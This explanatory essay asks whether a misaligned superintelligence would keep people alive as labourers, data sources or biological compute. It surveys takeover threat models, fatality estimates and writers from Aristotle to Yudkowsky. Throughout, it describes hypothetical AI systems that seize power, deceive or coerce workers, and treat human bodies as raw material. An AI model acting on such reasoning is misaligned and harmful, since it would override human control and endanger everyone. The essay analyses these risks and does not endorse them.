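# Would advanced AI use people as tools? Forced labour, human data and brains as computing hardware

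## What it would mean for an AI to use people

Some writers on the future of artificial intelligence have asked whether a powerful AI with goals of its own would keep people alive because it had a use for them. Most discussion of such systems concerns extinction or the loss of human control. In this narrower scenario, at least some people would survive as workers, sources of data, or computing hardware. This would be a form of instrumentalisation, which means treating a person as a means to one's own ends without regard for theirs.

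Labour is the easiest use to picture. An AI might convert a car plant to build robots that cannot yet thread a cable through a joint, so a man on the line has to do it. He wears a head camera and an earpiece, a voice tells him where to put his hands, and he cannot leave. Apart from the compulsion, this scene comes from published speculation. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, discuss a population of AI systems that depends on people with cameras and earpieces for some of its physical work. Lee, who is more doubtful than Cotra about robots, thinks an AI could in theory run a whole society this way, if people were willing, a decade or more before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost. He hopes people would not put up with it. The converted car plant comes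 from the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that unskilled workers might, as an intermediate step, take building instructions from superintelligent systems over their phones.

An AI that used people for data might confine a woman to a comfortable flat. Every day it would show her pairs of faces or sentences, ask which she prefers, and record her answers, pulse and eye movements. It would be building a model of how people choose, and would have no better source. She would be supplying human data, which means text, labels, judgements, recordings or measurements of people that are used to train or inform an AI.

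In the strangest case, the person does no work in the ordinary sense. Electrodes feed signals into the person's brain, and the AI reads the neurons' response as the result of a calculation. This is called biological compute, which is computation by living neurons, either in a person or in cultured tissue. Using a whole brain in a living body plainly means using a person, but it is doubtful whether a sheet of tissue in a dish is anyone who can be used.

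### An AI with goals of its own

The AI in such cases is usually a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. This definition follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually* (2016) quotes his description of an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". The definition covers only thinking, so a superintelligence could still have no way to lift a box, and it is not absurd to imagine one using the man on the assembly line.

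A misaligned AI has goals that differ from what its makers intended, but those goals need not be cruel. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes as a common misconception the belief that a misaligned AI would have to be conscious to pose a threat. It only has to choose actions that bring about some outcome. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) attributes the danger to indifference and compares it to pig farming. People keep pigs in cramped cages because they like bacon, not because they want to enslave the species. Indifference is a stronger condition than misalignment, though, since an AI could have the wrong goals and still care a little about people. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (2025), the economist Henry Thompson assumes complete indifference, giving human welfare zero weight in the AI's calculations.

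Most explanations of why such a system would want anything from people start from instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would pursue the same subgoals, such as acquiring resources. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that power and resources help with a wide range of goals, so an AI has reason to gather them whatever its final goal is. Thompson's example is an AI with a factory to clean, which will do better if it can collect the inputs it needs. He suggests adding thrift to the list of shared subgoals, because an AI that always takes the route that uses the fewest resources will get further towards its goal. These arguments leave open how people would be involved. People might count as a resource because of what they can do or what their bodies contain, or they might just live on land that contains a resource.

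*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, uses "takeover" to mean misaligned AI systems seizing effectively all power from humans. It excludes cases where the AI systems gain power through deals with people that they largely keep. An AI could use people without a takeover. For example, an AI with money and an internet connection could hire them under a functioning government.

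Companies and governments can also use people through AI, but the hypothesis about AI concerns work that serves the AI's own goal, with no person or institution behind it. A warehouse firm that lets software set the pace of work is using the software to pursue its own profit. Similarly, an AI agent that hires a courier because its user wanted a parcel delivered is serving the user's goal. The worker may not notice the difference, but it determines who could call off the work. *Misalignment or misuse?* treats the two dangers separately because reducing one can increase the other. An AI that faithfully serves its controllers will not seize power for itself, but it gives those controllers the means to take control of everyone else.

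### Used, killed, broken down or ignored

In all three cases, an AI can use a person only if that person is alive and able to function. This distinguishes use from three other outcomes.

The AI might kill people as obstacles, to prevent them from acting against its interests. *But why would the AI kill us* gives the usual reason, which is that a humanity that has just built one superintelligence could build another, and the second might be a real rival to the first. Redwood Research adds that a takeover plan that kills large numbers of people may be more likely to succeed, and that failed attempts along the way could also kill many.

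An AI might instead break people down for material. It would then have a use for what they and the living world around them are made of, rather than for what they can do. *But why would the AI kill us* estimates that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields roughly ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area, though it acknowledges that this figure was recalled from years earlier and not recalculated. The essay also answers the objection that there is far more energy elsewhere in the solar system. It argues that an AI would take the biosphere's energy as well as the sun's, provided the biosphere holds more energy than extracting it uses.

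An AI that ignored people could still do them great harm. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* considers being ignored perhaps the most likely outcome, with AI paying people as little attention as people pay plankton. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means an AI about as capable as a person in all areas.) But the essay also notes that people have ruined many rainforest species they were indifferent to. An AI that enclosed the sun to collect its light would freeze the Earth, even if it wanted nothing from anyone there.

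Farm animals illustrate the difference between using a living thing and using it as material. A farmer feeds and shelters a pig for months to get its carcass, while a beekeeper wants what living bees do. The hypothesis that AI would use people is about keeping them for what they do while alive, as a beekeeper keeps bees. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* makes a similar comparison when it says an AI might in some measure "farm" us. Its author thinks this could turn out rather well for people, as domestication arguably has for Bengal cats. Biological compute also counts as use in this sense, since neurons compute only while they live.

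People who are useful to an AI could later become unnecessary to it. Horses worked until cars replaced them, and then, as *But why would the AI kill us* points out, their numbers fell dramatically. Those that remain are kept because some people enjoy having them. Redwood Research mentions that an AI might spare people during a takeover because it needed human allies. Once it had won, it might have no reason to spare them.

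### The replacement test

Whether an AI would keep somebody for a use comes down to a comparison. Call *v* the value of the person's service to the AI. The person also needs upkeep, meaning the resources that keep a person alive and able to work, and the AI may have to guard against escape or sabotage. Call *a* what the resources spent on upkeep and guarding would yield in their best other use. The replacement test then says that an AI keeps a person for a use only if

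*v* > *a*

The name and the formula are this reference's own summary of the economic arguments, and the test assumes an AI that is indifferent to people. Both quantities are measured in the units of the AI's goal, such as number of paperclips for an AI that wants paperclips.

*a* is the output the AI gives up by using land, energy and machinery to keep a person instead of using them for something else. It can rise even if the person needs no more food or guarding than before, because the AI has found a better use for the land or energy. The man on the assembly line could therefore fail the test while working as well as ever.

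*v* has a ceiling, because however badly the AI needs the cable threaded, the man's service is worth no more to it than the cost of the cheapest alternative. That ceiling may be very high while no robot can do the job, but it falls to the cost of a robot once one can thread the cable. *But why would the AI kill us* describes the limiting case, in which a sufficiently capable AI stops trading with a person once it can rearrange that person's atoms into a better trading partner.

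Economists will want to apply comparative advantage here. A party has a comparative advantage in a task if it gives up the least other output by doing it, even if another party does it better. Thompson uses this to explain why an AI that is better than people at producing zinc might still leave the zinc to them and use its processing power for something more valuable. This gives people work, but it doesn't show that they would produce enough to cover their upkeep. In the discussion under the essay *AGI will not make labor worthless*, a reader objects that comparative advantage guarantees him work but not enough to eat. The author agrees, but argues that wages are likely to hold up for other reasons. The replacement test starts from the reader's objection.

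Time affects both sides. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* suggests that an AI might keep people for benefits they could provide later, to keep that option open, and *v* can include these possible benefits. How much they add depends on the AI's discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 for how much an agent values the next period relative to this one. A service years away counts for nearly as much as one today if the factor is near 1, and for almost nothing if it is near 0.

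The test also applies to each person separately, so having a use for some people would not protect the rest. Cotra asks whether an AI population might get by with one thousand or a few thousand human labourers. Lee guesses tens of millions, though he allows that the number could be only millions, or hundreds of millions, and even hundreds of millions would be a small fraction of everyone alive.

The argument depends heavily on the assumption of indifference. Redwood Research estimates that keeping humanity alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. An AI that cared about people even slightly might accept that loss even if *v* were zero, but an indifferent AI would have no reason to accept even a tiny loss without a return. Redwood Research puts the chance that the AI would have at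 least some small motive to keep people alive at perhaps 85 per cent, counting both what it cares about and what others might offer it in exchange. A reader who replied to the post put the chance at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. Both figures are guesses with no data behind them. Usefulness hardly figures in either estimate, so someone could expect most people to survive a takeover and still reject the idea that an AI would keep them for work.

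### Payment, deception or force

If a person passes the test, the AI still has to get the service out of them, which it could do by payment, deception or force. The man on the line might earn a wage, he might believe that he works for an ordinary robotics firm and never learn otherwise, or he might be a prisoner.

An indifferent AI would choose among these on cost alone. Wages give part of the gain to the worker, lies have to be kept up and may be discovered, and force requires guards, who add to *a*. In Thompson's simplest model, an AI that needs zinc can buy it or steal it, and it buys only when people can credibly threaten to punish theft. He applies the same reasoning to human labour, and to fraud and blackmail as well as force. He uses "enslavement" in an economic sense, to mean owning what a person produces without paying market compensation for it. On this account, an AI whose goals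 never changed could be a reliable employer in one decade and a slaveholder in the next, simply because people had lost the ability to retaliate.

Paying people does not by itself stop an AI from treating them as tools. An AI that pays workers only because wages cost less than guards has no more regard for them than one that locks them in, and Immanuel Kant's rule against treating people merely as means requires more than a wage. The difference still matters enormously to the workers, because those who can quit have some influence over their terms. People kept by force remain in the AI's power, possibly in great numbers and for a very long time, which connects the subject to suffering risk, or s-risk, the risk of suffering on a scale far beyond any that has existed on Earth.

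Writers on this question fall roughly into three camps. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, hold that a superintelligence would have no use for people. *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, on their website, sets out this position, and *So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* calls the consumption of the Earth for resources the most likely outcome. Cotra and Lee both expect AI systems to need human labour for a time, but disagree about whether that time is closer to ten years or to fifty. Thompson argues that people would stay worth trading with or taxing if the AI is patient enough, and Grace (2023), in *We don’t trade with ants*, disputes the common argument that the strong have no reason to trade with the weak.

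## Earlier versions of the idea, from Aristotle to the 1990s

Aristotle described some people as tools in the *Politics* (about 350 BC), where he discusses slavery as part of running a household. He reasons that a household needs tools and that some tools are alive. A ship's pilot, for example, uses both a lifeless rudder and a living look-out man as instruments. Aristotle considers a slave an instrument in the same sense, though the slave also belongs to his master. Benjamin Jowett translated Aristotle's description of the slave as "a living possession", while William Ellis wrote "an animated instrument", which is closer to the phrase most people now remember, "living tool".

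Aristotle then says that master craftsmen would not need servants, and masters would not need slaves, if every tool could do its own work by obeying or anticipating its owner's wishes. A shuttle would weave and a plectrum would play the lyre with no hand to guide them. He takes his examples of self-moving tools from myth, such as the tripods of Hephaestus, which walked into the gods' assembly by themselves. In terms of the replacement test, the self-moving shuttle lowers the ceiling on *v*, the value of the slave's service. Aristotle does not discuss what masters would then do with the slaves they already owned.

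Aristotle immediately qualifies this point by distinguishing tools for making something else, such as a shuttle, from things people simply use, such as a bed or a coat. He argues that life consists more of doing things than of making them, so a slave is properly an instrument of action, someone who helps the master live. It seems to follow that a household could still want slaves even if its cloth wove itself.

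Two other parts of Aristotle's argument return in later versions. The first is a division of labour between mind and body. He holds that whoever can foresee what needs doing is by nature the master, and whoever can only carry it out with his body is by nature the slave. The man on the assembly line with a voice in his ear is in the slave's position, with an AI supplying the foresight. The second is the claim that slavery is good for the slave. Aristotle writes that tame animals are better off under human rule because it preserves them, and that people use slaves and tame animals in much the same way. But he concedes that nature often gives a slave the soul of a free man, and he thinks master and slave share an interest only where their relation is natural, not where it rests on law and force.

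### Machines that need attendants

By the 1860s England had hundreds of thousands of power looms, but the mills were still full of workers. In *Capital Volume One* (1867), Marx quotes Aristotle, who imagined a shuttle that moved by itself, and recalls the Greek poet Antipatros, who praised the water-wheel for freeing slave women. Marx ironically pities these "heathens" for not understanding that machinery is "the surest means of lengthening the working-day".

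Marx's explanation is partly arithmetic. He holds that an owner's profit comes from surplus labour, the hours people work beyond those needed to support themselves. If 24 men each give one surplus hour in a twelve-hour day, the owner gets 24 surplus hours. If a machine lets the owner get by with two men, they work only 24 hours in total, so they could yield as much only if none of those hours went to supporting themselves. With fewer workers, the owner tries to get more out of each by keeping them at work for longer.

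Most economists now reject the premise that only living labour yields profit, and an AI would have even less reason to act on it. If its goal is to make paperclips, one made by a robot is as good as one made by a person. Marx's evidence from the mills is more useful. Lord Ashley told the House of Commons in 1844 that a worker following a pair of mules (large spinning machines) had to walk 8 miles in a twelve-hour day in 1815 and 20 miles in 1832. Also in 1844, Robert Gardner cut the working day at his two Preston mills from twelve hours to eleven and got the same output at the same cost. In silk factories, the number of spindles rose by 26.9 per cent between 1856 and 1862, while the number of workers fell by 7 per cent. So people were still needed to work the machines, but there were fewer of them for each machine and they had to work harder.

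In the chapter's account of the factory, available at Bibliomania, Marx also writes that a worker uses a tool in a craft, but in a factory "the machine makes use of him". The worker has to follow the machine's movements and becomes its "mere living appendage". Marx had made a similar point in his notebooks of 1857–58, in a passage that MR Online (2019) reprinted. He wrote there that the machine is the virtuoso, with a soul of its own in the mechanical laws that act through it, and that the science built into it confronts the worker as an alien power.

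In Marx's account, the worker depends on the factory and therefore on the capitalist, who takes the profit. Marx did not think the machine had goals of its own, so by the distinction drawn earlier between an AI's own goals and those of its owners, this is a case of people using other people through machinery. A mill that used workers without an owner would be close to what the hypothesis about AI describes.

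Samuel Butler imagined, at least half in jest, that people would serve machines with no human owner. In June 1863, while living in New Zealand, the Englishman sent a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines* to The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, under the name Cellarius. The letter applies the theory of evolution to tools. Butler argues that people keep and improve the machines that serve them best, and so do for machines what natural selection does for animals and plants. He writes that "we are ourselves creating our own successors", and expects future machines to have "patient slaves" to keep them fed.

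The slaves' duties would include repairing machines, making dead ones into new ones and, above all, helping them reproduce. Butler thinks people would do well out of this, as horses and dogs do under human care. This is Aristotle's argument about tame animals, with people in the animals' place. Butler expects the machines to be kind because they could not exist without people, but he is inconsistent about how long that dependence would last. He writes that the birth of new machines will "remain always in our hands". A few lines later, he writes that people are indispensable only until machines develop reproductive organs, which he thinks may well happen because people have an interest in bringing it about. He ends by calling for the destruction of every machine.

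Butler later recalled in a preface to his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872) that he wrote the letter before any other part of the book. The novel's narrator visits a country that has destroyed its machinery and translates the treatise that persuaded its people to do so. The treatise fills three chapters in the Project Gutenberg edition and develops the letter's hints into arguments.

In Samuel Butler's Erewhon, a writer answers the objection that machines cannot be a form of life because they do not reproduce without people. He replies that red clover cannot reproduce without the bumblebee, yet nobody concludes that clover has no reproductive system. The bee is part of that system, and people could be part of the machines' system in the same way. Butler's machines do not need to plan this, because competition pushes people to keep improving them. Anyone who neglects his machinery falls behind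 those who improve theirs, and may die as a result. Butler's idea is therefore quite different from the fear of a misaligned AI, which would choose to use people.

The treatise also gives examples of people serving as temporary parts of machines. When one railway engine whistles a warning to another, the second gives way only after its driver hears the whistle. The writer expects that engines will one day be built to detect the sound themselves. Until then the driver is in effect a sensor, a rough early example of a person whose value lies in information. Steam engines already do without muscle because they burn their own fuel, whereas a plough gets its power from what the ploughman or his horse eats. Citing a man of science, the writer adds that an animal's work and heat add up to no more than burning its food would have given. The same limit undermines the premise of *The Matrix*, the 1999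 film in which machines farm people for power.

Butler also compares a worker's upkeep to an engine's. The engine driver obeys his masters because they give him food and warmth, and he will stop driving if they withhold them, much as an engine stops without enough fuel.

Towards the end, the Erewhonian writer reports the case for giving in. Its supporters see "no occasion for anxiety" about human happiness as long as man "continues to be in any way profitable to the machines". That is nearly the replacement test, offered as reassurance. He rejects it mainly because the thought of anything surpassing his race horrifies him. His own remarks about the driver's ears and the engine's fuel would have given him a better answer. Both describe services that machines would stop needing, or had already stopped needing, so the reassurance would hold only while machines still needed people.

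### The last man in *R.U.R.*

Half a century later, the Czech playwright Karel Čapek wrote about machines that make this judgement and get it wrong. His play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot", from the Czech for forced labour. Its robots are artificial workers of flesh and blood, made in a factory. According to the plot summary in Seton Hill University's *RUR*, mechanisation has made people superfluous and human fertility is falling by the time the robots revolt. In their manifesto, the robots order the extermination of the human race and add that "Work must not cease!"

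When the robots storm the factory, two of them drag in Alquist, a builder who has refused to shoot, and ask whether to kill him. Their leader, Radius, tells them to do it, then changes his mind. He says that Alquist works with his hands "like a robot" and that the robots will need houses, so they spare him to serve them.

This is the plainest form of use for labour, but the robots need human knowledge more than labour, because they do not know how to make more robots. Helena, the wife of the factory's director, has burned both copies of the manuscript containing the formula. The besieged managers had decided, before they discovered this, to offer the manuscript in exchange for safe passage, because they reckoned the robots would die out within twenty years without it. One of the managers, Dr Gall, had made the crucial ingredients himself. He thought it might take him years of experiments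 to recover the method, but the robots kill him along with everyone else who might have helped.

In the last act, the factory's machines produce only lumps of flesh, and a committee of robots comes to Alquist for the formula. They threaten to kill him, and he tells them to go ahead. They also offer him any price he likes. In another English version of Čapek's play, Radius offers him the whole earth, after a year in which eight million robots have died. Threats and offers both fail because Alquist is a builder and never knew the formula. The robots would also struggle to tell if he were withholding it, since a guard can check whether a wall is being built but not what a man remembers.

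Čapek adds knowledge to the list of things for which a machine might keep a person, and he shows that its value can be hard to judge in advance. Radius judged people by whether he could see them working with their hands. He killed those who had no visible use, and so destroyed the only expertise that could have saved his kind. Any system that depends on skills it has never had to exercise faces the same general problem. A superintelligence would presumably check more carefully before it killed anyone, though, and Čapek's plot needs the robots to have overlooked something rather obvious. The robots' dependence also ends in the play, when two of them fall in love and Alquist sends them off as a new Adam and Eve.

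### People as components

In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), Norbert Wiener objected on moral grounds to organisations treating people as machine parts. Wiener was the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He argued that if an organisation uses people as cogs and levers, they are parts of a machine, and it hardly matters that they are flesh and blood.

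Wiener was also less hopeful than Aristotle, who had thought self-moving tools would remove the need for slaves. Wiener called the automatic machine the economic equivalent of slave labour, and warned that anyone who competes with slave labour has to accept its conditions. The ceiling on *v* has the same effect in the replacement test. Like Marx, however, Wiener was writing about what people do to one another with machines.

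Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, placed the components inside a machine with its own mind. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He considered human extinction possible but perhaps not the most frightening outcome, and suggested imagining something worse by thinking of the different ways people relate to animals.

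Vinge expected that a world of superhuman minds would still have plenty of uses for minds of roughly human ability, which could run autonomous devices or handle the lower functions of a much larger mind, as background programs do in a computer. Some might only process signals. Others might be very like people, but with a single-minded dedication that would have put a person in a mental hospital in 1993.

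Vinge adds that perhaps none of these creatures would be flesh-and-blood humans. That weakens the idea that people would be kept for use, because work at the human level does not require people. If a superintelligence can make a component with human abilities that needs no food and has no wish to leave, that component would do the work instead of a person. Vinge thought these components might be the closest thing left to what is now called human. He also mentions the statistician I. J. Good's rule that one should treat one's inferiors as one would want one's superiors to treat oneself. He found the rule wonderful, but admitted that most of his friends didn't believe it, because it is so hard to say what the stronger party would gain.

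Elsewhere in the essay, Vinge describes people who already worked as part of a larger computing system. He suspected that the computers of 1993 would break down under their own complexity without the "group mind" of Usenet, an early network of discussion groups where people who ran computers helped one another. He also proposed research on composite systems that would rely on biological life for guidance. He wanted to extend human intelligence, so these are not cases of exploitation, but they come closer than anything in Butler or Čapek to putting living things inside a computer.

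In *March of the Machines* (1997), Kevin Warwick, a British professor of cybernetics, returned to the idea of ordinary human labour, describing a future in which intelligent machines are in control and keep people as workers. The arrangement resembles Butler's domestication, but Warwick offers it as a warning about where real research might lead. The machines would have no need for human workers, a difficulty Vinge had raised four years earlier, unless people were cheaper than any labourers the machines could build.

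### What the machines still lacked

These seven writers wrote much more about labour than about human data or biological compute. They also made different assumptions about how many abilities machines would continue to lack.

| Writer | How people are used | What tools or machines lack |
|---|---|---|
| Aristotle | Labour | The ability to work unattended |
| Marx | Labour, for an owner's profit | The ability to run without attendants |
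| Butler | Labour, including reproduction; in *Erewhon*, also the senses | Reproductive organs and hearing |
| Čapek | Labour, then knowledge | The formula for making robots |
| Wiener | Labour, as parts of an organisation | No particular ability; the objection is moral |
| Vinge | Computation by human-level minds, perhaps none of them human | Nothing that requires a living person |
| Warwick | Labour | Not intelligence; perhaps cheap manual work |

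Human data appears only in rough form, as the engine driver's hearing and the formula the robots want from Alquist. None of the seven describes an AI running its calculations on a captive human brain, though Vinge describes the computation without using a human brain for it.

In Aristotle, Marx, Butler and Čapek, people are needed because there is something machines cannot yet do, though each case includes signs that this might change. Looms came to need fewer workers, Butler expected engines to hear for themselves, and Čapek's robots may learn to have children. Vinge started with minds that had no such limit, and he found work for human-level intelligence but no clear need for human beings. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom later developed more fully the argument that such minds might not need people.

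## The view that a superintelligence would have no use for people

The most quoted sentence on this subject comes from Yudkowsky's *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (2008), a chapter in a collection that Bostrom and Milan Ćirković edited. Yudkowsky wrote that an AI neither hates you nor loves you, "but you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". A draft of the chapter (Yudkowsky, 2006) is dated 31 August.

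The famous sentence comes at the end of a scenario about an AI that thinks a million times faster than a person. The AI works out how proteins fold, and about a week later it has molecular nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things atom by atom. Yudkowsky admits that he is making the scenario up, and that an AI with some 19,500 years of subjective time to think might find a better route. Once it has such machines, the AI doesn't need robot armies, blackmail or economic coercion, because it can rearrange the matter of the solar system to suit its goal. It therefore no longer has a reason to make anyone do anything, and uses people only as raw material.

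Yudkowsky later put the point in economic terms. Bryan Caplan (2016), an economist debating him, quotes a version about a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The AI doesn't hate you, but leaving you alive has an opportunity cost, since it could have made paperclips out of you. This is cost *a* in the replacement test, except that Yudkowsky also counts the person's own body among the resources the AI could use for something else. His argument also needs the orthogonality thesis, that a very intelligent agent could pursue almost any goal. If intelligence made the AI kind, it might leave people alive despite the opportunity cost. Caplan agreed that AIs would not automatically be nice, but found the rest of the wording too full of jargon to say whether he agreed with it.

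Taken literally, the sentence suggests that an AI would use people's bodies, but people could also die if it took other things they depend on. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, shortly before his book with Yudkowsky came out, Soares said that if AIs don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, people tend to die as a side effect. For example, a paperclip maximiser that took all the electricity and steel for an otherwise ordinary paperclip factory would kill a great many people, even if it never used their bodies.

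In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom used the term "infrastructure profusion" for an AI turning a large part of the reachable universe into equipment for its goal. In one of his examples, somebody asks an AI to evaluate the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture in mathematics. The AI converts the solar system, including the atoms of the people who wanted the answer, into computers to work on it.

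Giving an AI a more modest goal might not limit the resources it uses. Bostrom imagines an AI that has to make a million paperclips. After the millionth, it still can't be certain that it has counted correctly, so it keeps building equipment to check. Even an AI that needs only a 95 per cent chance of success might choose a plan that uses everything within reach, because such a plan also meets the target. An engineer could presumably give the AI a reason to use fewer resources, and Bostrom's examples are less persuasive for a system with many competing goals. But in his account, the AI treats people as raw material or possible threats and doesn't use them to work on its infrastructure.

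Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us* that people might build a rival superintelligence. An AI that kept people as workers would therefore have to watch them constantly while they tried to evade surveillance, a problem farmers don't have with cows. Soares thinks it would be much easier to take the people apart. One commenter under the essay disagreed that guarding people would be so hard, arguing that several superintelligent guards for each person would need few resources compared with feeding that person, because the AI would only be making more copies of machines it already had everywhere.

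### Why the best worker would not be a person

An AI could have a use for a person's atoms and a better use for the person. The case against this is an argument about design, which Yudkowsky and Soares make on the website of their 2025 book, If Anyone Builds It. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Whatever an AI wants done, whether threading a cable or judging a picture, some physical system would do it at the lowest cost.
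2. Evolution shaped people to survive and have children, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if an unaltered human being were that system.
3. A superintelligence could design and build something closer to the best system.
4. If it is indifferent to people, it has no reason to go on using them once it has done so.

Yudkowsky and Soares take their evidence from tasks in which machines have already overtaken people. In chess, a person working with an AI plays worse than the AI alone, and doctors who combine their own judgement with an AI's often diagnose less accurately than the AI does by itself. In such cases *v*, the value of the service, is below zero, and an AI would turn down the help even if upkeep were free. They expect the same when a superintelligence builds a power plant or designs an experiment, because people would slow it down. Chess and diagnosis are weaker evidence about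 manual work, because the man on the assembly line is doing something that the machine can't yet do at all.

Some people argue that human advice would stay valuable because it comes from a different kind of mind. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a superintelligence could design minds that vary far more than human minds do, and run them on much less energy.

They also write, "Happy, healthy, free people aren't the most efficient solution to almost any problem." They are addressing readers who hope that being useful would secure them a good life. But a captive worker doesn't have to be happy, healthy or free, so the sentence by itself doesn't rule out keeping one. The design argument, if it works, does rule that out, because a purpose-built machine would outperform a miserable person as well.

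In a question-and-answer session after Yudkowsky's interview on the podcast Bankless, published as *Transcript*, a listener objected that an AI would need people because it has no way to act in the physical world without them. The listener added that even in Yudkowsky's own story of how the world might end, the AI relied on people to make the virus that killed everyone.

Yudkowsky asked the audience to imagine a civilisation of a billion John von Neumanns (a mathematician famous for his quick mind), thinking 10,000 times faster than people and connected to the world only through the internet. It would not be content to work through human hands, which would seem "glacially slow", but getting people to do things would probably be the quickest way to start. With their help it would build nanofactories, which assemble products from molecules, and then it would no longer need people. It would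 not have to tell anybody what was going on in the meantime. One of the hosts, David Hoffman, suggested that this depended on robotics advances that nobody had made. Yudkowsky said it depended only on the AI being clever enough to make them.

Yudkowsky accepts that an AI would use people, but only briefly. How long it would need them depends on whether invention is mostly a matter of thinking. He refers doubters to *Nanosystems*, Eric Drexler's theoretical study of molecular machines, but nobody has built the kind of factory it describes. If the AI had to learn from slow physical experiments, it might need human hands for years, however fast it thought.

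Cows look like a counterexample to the design argument, since people are much cleverer than cows and still keep them in enormous numbers. Yudkowsky answers that people have not yet outdone natural selection, which designed the cow. People have a use for cows because cows turn grass into meat and people can't make anything else that does. Soares adds that the number of cows may collapse if people succeed in growing meat in laboratories.

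This reply makes the argument more precise but also more demanding, because it requires the AI to beat evolution at design, which is harder than beating people at thinking. An AI could be far cleverer than any engineer and still be unable to make a hand as cheap, dexterous and self-repairing as a human one. Yudkowsky expects superintelligences to do better than natural selection. The argument is strong for an AI that has reached that point, but an AI could plausibly take over before reaching it.

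The AI would also have to pay for the replacement. Suppose a machine costs *K* to design and build, and then saves *s* every year compared with keeping a person. If the AI's discount factor is *δ* per year, a saving that begins at once and continues for ever is worth

*s* / (1 − *δ*)

today, and the AI will build the machine if this is more than *K*. With a discount factor of 0.99, it would pay up to a hundred years' savings, and with a factor of 0.5 only two. A patient AI would therefore replace people even where the machine was only slightly better. The design work would also have to be paid for only once, however many workers the machine replaced.

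The argument is hardest to make for services that by definition must come from humans. If an AI wanted to know how people behave, or wanted the approval of real people, no machine would be a perfect substitute. Yudkowsky and Soares think very few of the goals an AI might have would require people in this way. They suspect that those who disagree started from an outcome they like and then looked for reasons an AI would want it.

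Counting the goals an AI could have is a poor way to judge which goals it is likely to have. Developers train AI systems on human writing and human approval, so goals involving people may be much more common than if goals were drawn at random. Ryan Greenblatt, whose estimates of deaths Redwood Research published, notes that people are very prominent in training. He adds that an AI that reflected on its goals would probably settle on something less specific than the fate of the people now alive.

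### How little human atoms are worth

Human bodies contain very little of the solar system's matter. In one rough estimate, an AI is confined to the solar system and wants only matter. At 70 kilograms each, 7.5 billion people weigh 5.25 × 10¹¹ kilograms. The planets weigh about 2.6 × 10²⁷ kilograms, most of it in Jupiter, so human bodies make up about two parts in ten quadrillion (2 × 10⁻¹⁶) of the planetary material.

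An AI that spared only the bodies would still kill everyone, since people can't live in a vacuum. So the estimate allows for a space station with a thousand kilograms of hardware for each kilogram of person, which raises the share to about 2 × 10⁻¹³. If the AI needs thirty years to turn the planets into spaceships, housing everybody would delay it by about a fifth of a millisecond. Uploading people, or copying their minds into computers, might take only a millionth as much material as the station. Leaving the whole Earth alone would set the AI back far more. The same author guesses that it would delay the AI by about a year, give or take a factor of ten, and deprive it of roughly a billionth of everything it could eventually have.

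Mass is a misleading measure early on, however, because Jupiter is far away and its gravity makes material hard to remove. An AI just starting to build would find carbon, metal ores and working power stations on the Earth's surface, where people live. Its first months of industry could be the most dangerous for them, even if the atoms in their bodies later became a negligible share of the material it could use.

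The estimate also doesn't refute Soares's argument, because an indifferent AI would not accept even a fifth of a millisecond's delay without gaining something from it. Soares thinks the delay matters because the universe is expanding, so an AI that sends out its probes later will reach fewer galaxies.

The low figures don't strengthen the case for keeping people as workers either. A machine that could replace a person would also need few resources, which lowers the ceiling on *v*, so a person's work might not cover even a very small upkeep. If the guesses about uploading are anywhere near right, an AI that wanted human thinking could run it on a computer that used a tiny fraction of the material a living person needs. This argument would not apply to an AI that cared about people themselves, because a substitute would not give it what it wanted.

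### Surviving without being useful

Greenblatt accepts much of the pessimists' argument. He thinks everyone would die, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion, if misaligned AIs had effectively all the power, didn't care about people and had no outside incentive to keep them alive. But he doubts that the AIs would be completely indifferent. He guesses that a takeover would kill about 50 per cent of people now alive, averaged over the ways it might go, with a 25 per cent chance of human extinction.

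Redwood Research breaks these figures down by cause:

| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Deaths more broadly |
|---|---|---|
| By-product of industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a high fraction of people die |
| The takeover itself, if expansion has not caused extinction | 5% | About 25% of people die on average |
| An AI that wants to kill people or drastically alter them | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |

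Greenblatt reaches the 25 per cent for industrial expansion by starting from the 85 per cent chance that an AI would have at least a small motive to keep people alive. He supposes this motive would fail to save them about 15 per cent of the time, which leaves a roughly 72 per cent chance that it exists and is enough. He then adds a little for AIs that don't want to expand quickly. The motive could fail because the AI was too impatient to accept a month's delay, or because several AIs were racing one another and none could risk slowing down. It could also be such a low priority that the AI never acted on it.

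Greenblatt calls these "pretty low-effort notes" on a very speculative topic, and his figures are best read as a way of making his reasoning explicit. He counts some things as death that other people might not, such as changing someone against their will into a very different person. The survivors might not keep the Earth. An AI with only a slight motive to keep people alive might move them into a shelter and boil the oceans.

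The main dispute is over how an AI would come to care at all. Yudkowsky agrees that a very small amount of care would be enough, but thinks it would be as hard to produce as complete care. He compares it to a computer system that behaves like DOS nearly all the time and like Windows 11 for a tiny fraction of it, which would still require someone to write all of Windows 11.

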